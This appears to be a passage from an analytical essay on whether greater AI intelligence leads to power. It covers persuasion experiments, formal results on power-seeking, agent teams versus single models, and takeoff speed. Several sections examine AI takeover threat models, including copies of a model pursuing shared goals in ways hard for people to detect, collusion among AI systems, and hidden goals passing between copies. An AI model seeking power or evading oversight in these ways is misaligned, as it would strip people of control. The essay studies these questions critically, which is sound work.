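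A narrower definition, such as skill with abstract concepts or McCarthy's "computational part", avoids the circularity. But then the claim that this narrower quality brings power needs evidence, and Patel thinks the most powerful people are poor evidence for it. He suspects that extreme power correlates even less with abstract intelligence than with height, though he gives no figures. In his view, power comes mainly from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives its president a lot of authority. Games like Go and Diplomacy are misleading about this because they reward strategic reasoning and leave out most other sources of power.

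Patel doubts that current training will give AI a politician's skills and drives, since it makes models better at specific, valuable tasks such as programming. He does not deny that a digital mind could have these traits, or that an AI could seek power. His account of training fits the advances of 2026 fairly well. However, selling, negotiating and managing people are valuable too, so developers have a commercial reason to train models in the political skills he has in mind.

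Citing the economist Garett Jones, Patel also says that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, whereas a nation's IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does. He thinks this is because most of the benefit of intelligence goes to other people. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. The national correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because rich countries have better schools and nutrition, which raise test scores. Patel nevertheless expects, based on this contrast, that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways and that no single AI will outthink the world.

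Patel's critics use the same contrast between individuals and nations against him. A developer can run thousands of copies of one AI model, so a model may resemble a nation more than an individual inventor like Trevithick. One reader who replied to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that humans depend on one another partly because they have different talents. A brilliant physicist may understand little about social matters, while a politician may not know what physics makes possible. An AI with the right training could combine both kinds of understanding, and its copies could pursue shared goals in ways that would be hard for people to prevent or even detect.

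This reply answers Patel's comparison between individuals, but not his point about authority. Ten thousand copies without a bank account or legal standing still need somebody's cooperation, or a way to do without it. The reply does blur his distinction between firms that outcompete people and an AI that outthinks them, because a firm in which copies of one model did all the work would fit both descriptions.

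### Brains or culture?

The gorilla argument generalises from one pair of species, or a few similar pairs. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post by a self-described non-expert, argues that other cases don't fit. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than leopards, but they don't control what happens to leopards, and leopards sometimes kill them. Katja Grace of AI Impacts makes the same point about elephants and gnats in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). If more intelligent animals generally controlled less intelligent ones, we should see this in species other than humans. It looks more as if a species gains this control by crossing a threshold, and only humans have crossed it.

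Humans seem to have needed more than a large brain to become powerful. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, but people began to farm only about 12,000 years ago and to write about 5,000 years ago. In a passage from *Better without AI*, quoted in a comment on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, the writer David Chapman concludes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He credits their later rise to cultural evolution and says the industrial revolution was almost certainly not due to an increase in innate intelligence.

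The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the fullest case for this view in *The Secret of Our Success*. As another commenter summarises it, humans are unusually good at learning from demonstration and at living in large groups, so useful techniques accumulate over many generations. Chimpanzees beat humans on some tests of working memory. Stranded European explorers often died for lack of local knowledge in places where local people lived comfortably. Some small, isolated societies lost the ability to make complex things such as boats.

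Chapman probably overstates his case. Long before anyone farmed, hunter-gatherers had settled Australia and the Americas, and no other ape had spread nearly as far. They also relied on cooking and grinding food, techniques that each generation had to learn from the last. Learning from a culture also requires a capable brain, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't learn algebra. Intelligence may therefore have been necessary but not sufficient for human dominance.

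On Henrich's account, an AI's power would depend on how much culture it inherits. An AI with a human-level mind and nothing else would be about as powerful as a genius in the Stone Age, who, in Grace's example, might struggle all day to get a pot of water. But language models train on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so they begin with much of what humanity has written down. One commenter on the forum post doubted that a model trained in 1950, even with today's computers and code, could have done very much, because there was no internet to train it on.

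Grace guesses that AI systems will outdo humans at extracting knowledge from this shared stock and at coordinating with each other. She has two reservations. Some knowledge isn't written down, because people learn it by copying customs or build it into factories. And what someone can do with shared knowledge depends on whether others employ, pay, listen to or elect them, all of which humans could refuse to do for AI systems.

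Grace also thinks people confuse what a person can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. By this reasoning, an AI twice as clever as any human would get somewhat more of the same technology as everyone else, rather than technology twice as good. This is persuasive for one AI slightly above the human level, but the combined ability of all AIs matters too. Grace thinks that AIs with slightly more ability in total than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but that AIs equal to a million modern civilisations probably could.

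If the threshold separating humans from gorillas was the ability to accumulate knowledge, humans have already crossed it, and AI could differ from them only in how fast it accumulates knowledge. That difference might still be huge. In a world full of much faster minds, humans might be like someone who wakes up for one day a month and soon loses track of events. But the gorilla comparison is not evidence that the gap between humans and AI would be as large as the gap between gorillas and humans.

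### Ability and success among humans

Sweden has unusually good data on whether clever people rise to the top, because the army tested virtually every young man when military service was compulsory. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) combined the army's measures of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height at age 18 with data on nearly all male chief executives of Swedish companies. They then looked at the men's positions between 2004 and 2010.

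The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5 per cent of the population on the three traits combined. Among a million men, about 50,000 would equal or surpass him, and very few of them run a large company. In an earlier version of the study, Adams and colleagues found that large-company chief executives were in the top 0.2 per cent for pay, and that the traits explained less than a quarter of the premium that chief executives earned over the general population. Compared with other highly skilled professions, chief executives stood out most for non-cognitive ability. Adams and colleagues concluded that the traits appear "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching the top.

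Patel's critics can point out that pay rose with the traits in close to a straight line. But another Swedish study, which followed 59,387 men for 11 years, suggests that the link between pay and intelligence weakens at the top. According to PsyPost's *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall*, men with higher cognitive scores generally earned more, though not among the very highest earners. Grace describes elected representatives as slightly smarter than average. She also cites estimates that an American with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, which is helpful but too little to amount to domination.

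These correlations may be weak partly because some intelligent people don't want powerful jobs. Knüpfer, who co-wrote the chief-executive study, suggested to Science Norway that many of the smartest people may think the pressure and uncertainty of the job aren't worth the pay.

There is also a statistical reason not to extend such findings to superintelligence. The people in these studies may differ too little in intelligence to show what a very large difference would do. Suppose that power is the sum of ability and everything else, such as wealth, charm and luck:

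power = a + e

Suppose power is the sum of ability and everything else, and that among humans the two are unrelated and average 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Ability then explains only a tenth of the variation in human power, because 1² / (1² + 3²) = 0.1. A machine with an ability of 30 that is three standard deviations below the human average in everything else would have a total of 30 − 9 = 21. A human four standard deviations above average in both would have only 4 + 12 = 16. So ability could matter little among humans and still be decisive for the machine.

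The result changes if the two parts multiply, so that power is a × e, where e now stands for access to money, offices and equipment. An agent with no access then has no power, however high its ability. Reality is probably a mixture of the two formulas, since a clever agent can earn money it lacks but can't so easily earn the right to vote or the loyalty of an army. We can't tell from data on humans which formula applies to a superintelligence, because nobody in the data has an ability of 30.

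Grace disputes the idea that humans are nearly identical in ability. In chess, she puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 Elo points, and the gap between amateur play and random moves at perhaps 400 to 2,800. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. If human ability varies as widely in other areas, the effects of intelligence on power should already be visible among humans. This is a reasonable argument against dismissing the human data entirely. But chess ratings partly reflect years of practice, so differences in intelligence explain only part of the gap between players.

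### Limits on what thinking can achieve

How far performance can improve beyond the human level varies by task, as Narayanan and Kapoor's contrast between chess and forecasting suggests. A superintelligence could not win at noughts and crosses more often than a careful child, and Grace suspects that forks are already about 95 per cent as good as they can be. AI Impacts reasons that humans would not be at much of a disadvantage if they were already close to the best possible performance on many skills, perhaps with help from narrow AI, but would be at a serious disadvantage if they were far below it on important skills.

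Some tasks leave little room for greater intelligence to help because they are impossible, not because they are easy. Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos theory to show this in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially until prediction fails. Weather simulations are good for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than a guess based on the local historical climate. More intelligence would not remove the uncertainty, because no instrument can measure the starting conditions perfectly.

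Heninger (2023) works through the example of pinball. Each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers, the uncertainty in its position grows by a factor of about five. If the uncertainty at the start is δ₀, then after n bounces it is

δₙ = δ₀ × 5ⁿ

After 12 bounces, the error has grown about 244 million times, so an initial error the size of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, has become more than two centimetres, roughly the size of a bumper. Better measurement helps very little, since an instrument 125 times as precise would extend the forecast by only three bounces.

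Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict. Even a superintelligence would then have trouble gaining precise, long-term control over a person. They stress that the question is unsolved, because individual neurons can behave chaotically without the whole brain doing so.

Their critics reply that an agent can often get what it wants without a forecast. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that humans manage to plan despite living among chaotic systems, which an argument from chaos alone would wrongly rule out. Engineers can also make some chaotic systems predictable by controlling them. For example, a double pendulum swings chaotically on its own, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* adds that the more an agent controls outcomes,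 the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts. In the forum discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, another reader expects a capable planner to choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable events, much as a farmer can build a greenhouse instead of forecasting next month's frost.

These replies show that chaos doesn't cap power overall, but it does make some routes to power slower or more expensive, because control takes equipment and energy that forecasting would not. The greenhouse, for example, costs money and requires someone to own the land.

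Experiments are another constraint, since even a fast thinker has to wait for their results. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that most people underestimate how radical the benefits of AI could be. Yet he predicts in a footnote that AI will keep getting smarter quickly while "non-intelligence factors" eventually limit its effect. A superintelligence might need far fewer experiments than humans do because it could learn more from each one, but no one knows how many fewer.

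Grace notes that in contests between opponents, unlike in other tasks, a small edge can decide who wins even if neither side performs well in absolute terms. A slightly better weather forecast might win a battle, though it does little to improve the harvest. Power over others depends on such contests. But an edge lasts only until the other side matches it. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing equally brilliant AI defence lawyers, leaving the courts no different from before.

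### Persuasion

If power rests on trust and cooperation, as Patel says, then a machine can gain it by persuading people. The best evidence on this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments that tested persuasion on 6,923 people. In the first three, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. For comparison, some participants chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

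The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. The best performers could win £1,000. The AI still did better than every group:

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion beyond the neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
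| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 of the 56) | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved a little, though chance could explain the difference. No individual human beat the AI's average by more than chance would produce.

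In the last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the neutral chat, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

But the AI won by writing more and replying faster, not through deeper insight into people. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false. *Evaluating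 Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with similar results, in which factual richness mattered more than personalisation or a larger model.

This result is a problem for both sides of the dispute. Patel's remark that physicists don't run the world is not very reassuring if a machine can persuade people better than champion debaters without being wiser than they are. Yet the result doesn't show that power rises with intelligence in the narrow sense, since the machine's advantage came from speed and volume. Someone who counts speed as part of intelligence, which is a reasonable definition, can claim the result for Sutton's side, but a more intelligent model that wrote no faster might gain very little.

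The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither had a detectable effect on a new gift four and a half months later. Outside a paid study, few people will spend 14 minutes reading a stranger's arguments about policy, which limits how many people an AI could persuade this way. An AI that talked to the same person every day might have a more lasting influence, but the researchers didn't test that. The AI also gained nothing for itself, because it argued for positions the researchers assigned and raised money for a charity.

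### Being able to gain power and seeking it

An agent could be capable of gaining power but not want it, like Knüpfer's intelligent Swedes who preferred not to run a company. Many AI safety researchers expect AI agents to want power because of instrumental convergence, the idea that certain goals are useful for achieving almost any other goal. An agent trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess would both benefit from money, computing power and not being switched off. Steve Omohundro and Bostrom popularized this argument, and later writers grouped such goals under the term "power-seeking".

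In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) tries to state the idea precisely. He models an agent that makes a series of choices and always maximises its expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes to the agent, weighted by their probability. In each situation, the agent can choose from a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes, and a wider set gives it more power. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utilities at random, without favouring any outcome.

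He then proves two simple results. If one situation offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the wider set of lotteries extends beyond the narrower one in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get there. Extra money or energy could come close to this second case by making the agent better at whatever it wants to do.

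The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has objected that if power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without sacrifice, it is trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney answers that his definition of power doesn't refer to the agent's own ends, and that his results still predict which risks an agent would take. But he concedes that real choices nearly always involve giving something up, so two situations will rarely be as easy to compare as his simplest results require.

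He proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what a random agent will prefer. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes. In situation A, it can rule out any one of them and has an equal chance of each of the other three. In situation B, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, for which three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0, gets 1 in A by ruling out the bad outcome, but only 5/6 on average in B. An agent that is hard to please, for which one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, averages 1/3 in A and 1/2 in B. Neither situation offers more power overall, because the first agent benefits more from being able to rule out an outcome and the second from being able to make one more likely.

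An agent can also want power without wanting to take it from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the order without taking power from the others. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, which is likely if an AI's goals differ much from those of the people around it.

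Grace gives a more everyday reason for doubt. She would like some good romance, and controlling the universe might help, but it would take so much effort and so many resources that she never considers it. An AI with modest or short-term goals might reason the same way. Tarsney also doesn't claim that developers will produce AI agents with random goals. Training might make them dislike seizing power, or give them values good enough that their power would do no harm.

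Tarsney's results have most force when an agent has a real chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the agent wants. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent expects a utility of 0.5 if it leaves things as they are, 1 if it wins near-absolute power, and 0 if it tries and fails. Trying is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If it would get 0.9 by leaving things alone, it needs a chance above 90 per cent. If it would get 0.5 by leaving things alone, but rivals are so strong that success would bring only 0.6, it needs a chance above 83 per cent. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little about AI agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything like absolute power.

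## Is the most capable system one agent or many working together?

Sutton's fourth step assumes that there are "most intelligent things" for power to flow to, but the greatest capability might belong to a group. Suppose one AI reads the medical literature, another designs molecules and a third runs laboratory robots, and together they find a drug that none of them could have found alone. It is unclear who would gain power. It might be the system that hands out the work, or the company that owns all three. If three companies own one each and can easily replace a partner that asks for too much, perhaps nobody gains much.

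### Services, markets and societies

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a model in which general intelligence is a property of a collection of AI products. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as an AI system that does a limited job within fixed limits on time and resources. A translation program fits this definition, but an agent that pursues an open-ended goal indefinitely does not.

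In Drexler's model, developers divide the work much as they divide research and development now, with different tools for different jobs. One of those jobs is developing new services, so AI could speed up its own progress, as Good expected, without any machine redesigning itself. Human goals keep the system coherent, because people decide which services they want. The system could also supply general-purpose agents, but Drexler thinks they offer no compelling value, since services can do the same work.

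That last claim is doubtful. Someone who wants to be rich has an obvious use for an agent that earns money unsupervised. Drexler also wrote before developers routinely trained one large model and adapted it to many jobs. Today the same model, given different instructions, often handles translation, programming and research. The tasks can still be bounded, as Drexler wanted, but the systems are less specialised than he suggested.

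*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, makes an economic case for specialisation. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the ability to perform any task humans routinely perform, might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each lack it. In the paper's example, one agent is assigned a financial report and asks a second to search for news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth analyses the trends, and the first writes the summary.

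Firms would build such chains because the best model is too expensive for most jobs and a cheaper specialist is good enough. Shared protocols would let agents find each other and pass on work, and either a coordinating agent or a market would decide which agent does each task. The agents might also form lasting groups, such as the automated firms that Patel expects. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a better coordinator could turn a loose network into a general intelligence quite suddenly, and that people might not notice because developers test systems one at a time.

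Part of their case is out of date. They describe individual models as patchy and put most models' time horizon on software tasks below three hours, but METR's estimate for the best agent had reached at least 16 hours by the following spring. A stronger single agent has fewer gaps for partners to fill. This doesn't weaken their argument from cost, which doesn't depend on those gaps.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the idea of a single giant mind. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, came from new ways of thinking together, while individual brains hardly changed. In their example, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, so the system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. They expect AI agents to split into copies, divide up subtasks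 and combine the results. Roles and institutions would hold this society together, just as a court works regardless of who the judge is.

They also report finding a society inside single models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out debates in which different perspectives question and correct each other, and the models became more accurate when the researchers encouraged this. But a model that debates itself is still one agent, just as a person who argues with herself before acting is still one person. The historical argument is better, though it doesn't show that power stays spread out. Sumerian scribes worked for temples and palaces, and a ruler could use the collective intelligence of a bureaucracy without sharing power with it.

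RAND, an American research organisation, published the loosest version of the collective view in an October 2026 paper. The paper covers the millions of models, agents and applications that are less advanced than the frontier models, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It argues that even ordinary machine intelligence becomes powerful because machines are fast, have enormous memories and cost little to copy. As the agents spread and coordinate, it argues, the ecosystem can do things no single model can, and it concludes that a distributed superintelligence is already here.

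By that standard, the world economy was superintelligent long before computers existed. The claim supports RAND's practical point that rules for a few leading laboratories will miss most of the AI in use, but it has less bearing on who holds power. Nobody assigns the tasks in this ecosystem, and it has no common goal, so although it could do a lot of harm, it could not set out to defeat anyone.

### The case for a single agent

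In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton observed that general methods that learn through computation had repeatedly overtaken methods that relied on human knowledge. He and Patel discussed the Go program AlphaZero, which learned entirely from experience and surpassed the already superhuman AlphaGo. A hand-built team of specialists relies on human ideas about how to divide a job, so if the pattern continues, a system with enough general training should eventually do better.

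Sutton himself called the lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70. It also counts only against divisions of labour that people design. A general system might learn for itself when to make copies and what work to give them.

A second argument is that agents lose information when they hand work to each other. Let Y be the right answer to a question, X the evidence one agent has read, and M the message it writes from that evidence to a colleague. A theorem called the data processing inequality states that

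I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A one-page summary of fifty documents can't reveal more about the answer than the documents do, and it will usually reveal less.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) infer that a single agent makes better use of a fixed amount of thinking than a team does, provided it can use all the information it is given. They tested three families of models on questions that require linking several facts, and single agents matched or beat teams given the same amount of thinking. But models often overlook things in very long documents, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when that happens or when someone is willing to pay for more computation.

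The theorem also assumes that one agent could have all the evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives an example where no agent does. Three agents each see one fair coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Any one or two of the tosses reveal nothing about the answer, but all three determine it. Rival companies or hospitals that won't share their records are in a similar position. In such cases, a single agent lacks access to some of the evidence, and more intelligence would not necessarily fix that.

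### Single agents against teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest direct comparisons of single agents and teams. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with each model working alone and in four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. In the third, agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a coordinator with direct conversation between members. The study covered 260 combinations in all, and every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and overall computing budget.

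The table compares two of the team designs with the single agent, showing each result as a relative change. In financial analysis, for example, the coordinated team raised the success rate from 35 to 63 per cent, a relative gain of 81 per cent.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Coordinated team | Separate agents, answers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | about 0 | −35% |
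| Office work | 63% | −1% | −11% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line jobs | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |

Teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average across all tasks and designs, but the results varied widely between tasks. Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes a single agent three steps, each dependent on the last. The coordinated team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

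Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This result held up best under the researchers' statistical checks. If it holds for later models, each improvement in single agents will make teams less useful for today's tasks, though people may then move on to harder tasks where teams help again.

Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in coordinated teams doing web research. In all three model families, teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than teams with weak workers and a strong coordinator. A designer with only a few strong models would therefore put a weaker one in charge, and the agent giving the orders would not be the most intelligent one. This result comes from a single benchmark, and for OpenAI's and Google's models, a team of only strong models did better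 than either mixture.

Many other studies have overstated the advantage of teams by comparing them with a single attempt by a single agent. Ten agents get ten attempts, and repeated attempts help even without teamwork. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt and the study also reported a baseline of repeated attempts. In 53 of them, the team did no better than that baseline. In one set of results, a model was right 67.0 per cent of the time on its own and 71.5 per cent after five copies debated. Taking the majority answer of the five copies before they debated gave 74.7 per cent.

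In November 2026, however, Wang, Chen and colleagues found a large benefit from teamwork that repeated attempts could not explain (*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*). They used copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, on 12 long tasks such as speeding up code for graphics chips and formalising a mathematical proof. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and an automatic scorer kept the best result. A group of 100 agents could work separately, in ten teams of ten, or as one team. Team members had no manager or fixed roles and shared what they learned on a forum.

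Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, with scores 27 per cent higher on average. They also beat the single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one, by 8 to 30 per cent. Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is

expected best = μ + σ × a(N)

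where a(N) is about 1.5 for ten attempts and 2.5 for a hundred. On one task, which involved classifying the nodes of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8. The best of a hundred should then score about 52.1 + 2.5 × 11.8, or roughly 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should reach about 92. A single team of 100 gets only one attempt, and from 64 to 100 members the average score actually fell.

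Kim and colleagues had estimated that teams larger than three or four would leave each agent too little thinking to be useful. Their teams split a fixed budget, so each added agent reduced the others' share, while each of Wang and colleagues' agents kept its full 12 hours. Other results also vary with the set-up. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens (the fragments of text that models process) per agent in groups of about eight. In *WybeCoder* (2026), where models wrote programs with proofs of correctness, splitting the work into subgoals helped Gemini 3 but hurt GPT-5 and two Claude models. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team had the highest average score, but its lead over one agent could have been due to chance, and the team cost 1.8 times as much.

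Wang and colleagues also compared their small model with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI. At the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, teams of the small model won on four of eight tasks. The most capable individual agent may therefore lose to many cheaper ones working together, at least where a computer can score the results. This gives some support to the view that power will stay distributed, since more developers can build a small model than a frontier one. But the owner of the stronger model can form teams too, and anyone running a hundred agents for 12 hours has to pay for the computers.

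### When do copies count as one actor?

All the agents in that experiment were copies of one model. An observer could count them as a hundred agents, ten teams or a single system whose operator keeps the best answer. That choice can greatly change a measure of concentration, as with the company whose sixty agents could count as one holder or sixty.

Shared weights (a model's trained parameters) are a poor test of whether copies of a model are one agent. Two companies suing each other might both use the same model, and its copies would argue opposite sides. Still, identical copies can probably cooperate more easily than unrelated agents. Tomašev and colleagues expect fewer conflicts among them and point out that one coordinator could communicate with every copy directly, without the layers of managers that a human organisation needs.

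*Paths to singleton* uses shared goals to test whether many agents count as one. The test works for copies that all want to eradicate malaria, but it fails when each copy wants to make money for its own client, because copies with the same instruction are then competitors. Even agents that want the same outcome may disagree about how to achieve it. Drexler argues that many agents are not equivalent to one, and that collusion between separate AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. His argument is more convincing for systems with different designs and training than for thousands of copies that are likely to reason in the same way.

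Shared command is the better test when the question is who could overrule whom. An army that obeys its general acts as one, even though its soldiers have different wishes and reasons for serving. Similarly, if ten thousand copies of a company's AI agent worked for ten thousand customers, they would ordinarily behave like ten thousand actors, and some would bargain against each other. But if the company could redirect all of them overnight, they would be one actor in a crisis. If the copies could refuse the order or organise without one, the number of actors would again depend on the copies' own goals.

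Sutton raises a further difficulty by asking whether an AI can merge a copy back into itself, for example to absorb what the copy has learned about Indonesia. Patel has described the extreme version, in which a central mind sends out a great many copies and absorbs everything they learn. If this worked well, a leading AI could learn in thousands of places at once and remain a single agent.

Sutton doubts that an AI could easily reabsorb its copies, mainly because they could corrupt it. The data in a returning copy could contain viruses or hidden goals that would change the mind that absorbed it. "You can lose your mind this way," he told Patel. A larger AI would have more copies to take back and so more chances to be corrupted. The problem is still mostly hypothetical, because current models learn little while they work, so their copies have little chance to diverge.

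There are ways to reduce the risk, but each has a drawback. The copy could send a written report, which is easier to inspect than altered weights but loses information. Developers could instead train a central model on the copies' combined experiences, an approach Drexler discusses using the example of self-driving cars, but corrupted experiences could still corrupt the model. The original could also accept only what it can check for itself, such as a mathematical proof, which it can verify step by step without trusting the copy. But very little of what a copy might learn about Indonesia can be proved, so the original would have to leave the rest of that knowledge with the copy and rely on it to cooperate.

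## Does a lead in AI grow or shrink?

Sutton's fourth step can be read as predicting a single leader only if the best AI's lead lasts or grows. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether it would on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, and again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011 (*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). He thought the increase would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and would happen inside one project, leaving its AI far more intelligent than anything else around.

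Hanson thought AI would develop more like farming or industry. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view that many people would gradually invent and improve many technologies over decades or centuries, each building on others' inventions, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. In essays that he and Yudkowsky later collected as a book, Hanson expected AI projects to trade and copy each other's improvements, so that no single project would get far ahead. Yudkowsky replied that an AI's improvements to itself would fit its own design and be of little use to a rival with a different one.

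Much of what has happened since supports Hanson on copying. Nearly all large language models descend from the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and anyone could use. The evidence is more mixed on whether one trained network can pass its knowledge directly to another. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that developers routinely carry over what one network has learned to other applications, and can merge two image generators with a common ancestor by averaging their weights. A reader replied that averaging seemed to work only for that kind of model. But rivals rarely need to merge networks, because they can learn much from each other's papers, products and former employees.

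The speed of an improvement doesn't determine how soon others copy it, since a slow one can stay secret for years and a fast one can spread within days. It therefore helps to work out first what happens to a lead when nothing leaks.

### A model of the race

Suppose a developer's AI has capability A, and that more capable AI helps to produce better AI. A simple way to write this is

dA/dt = k × Aᵖ

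where dA/dt is the speed of improvement, k is a constant that reflects the developer's staff and equipment, and p is the strength of the feedback. A follower takes exactly the same path, but three months later.

If p is below 1, capability keeps rising but its percentage growth slows, and the ratio of leader to follower falls towards 1. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays constant. With a doubling time of four months, for example, a three-month lead is three quarters of a doubling, so the leader is always 2^0.75, or about 1.7, times as capable as the follower. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the ratio grows without limit. The equation then makes capability infinite at a definite date, which is impossible, so something must eventually slow the leader down.

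The table gives an example of each case. The units are arbitrary and differ between the three.

| p | Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | After 1 year | 16 | 9 | 1.78 | 7 |
| 0.5 | After 5 years | 400 | 361 | 1.11 | 39 |
| 1 | Start | 1.68 | 1 | 1.68 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1 year later | 13.5 | 8 | 1.68 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 12 months before the infinite date | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.4 |
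| 2 | 1 month before it | 24 | 6 | 4 | 18 |

The absolute gap widens in all three cases, even where the follower is catching up in relative terms. A growing absolute gap on a chart is therefore not evidence that the leader's relative lead is growing.

For power over rivals, the ratio usually matters more. When two companies compete for the same customers, or an attacker tries to outwit a defender, the outcome depends on their relative strength. A gap of 7 is a serious disadvantage for a follower with 9, but a gap of 39 is a minor one for a follower with 361. The exception is an ability that appears at a certain level, such as designing a new kind of weapon. If that takes a capability of 400, the leader with 400 will be able to do it three months before the follower with 361, whatever the value of p.

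Ratios also need a suitable scale, such as the amount of useful work an AI does with a given amount of computing power. They mean little on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where, if scores grow steadily, an AI that stays a fixed time behind the leader also stays a fixed number of points behind.

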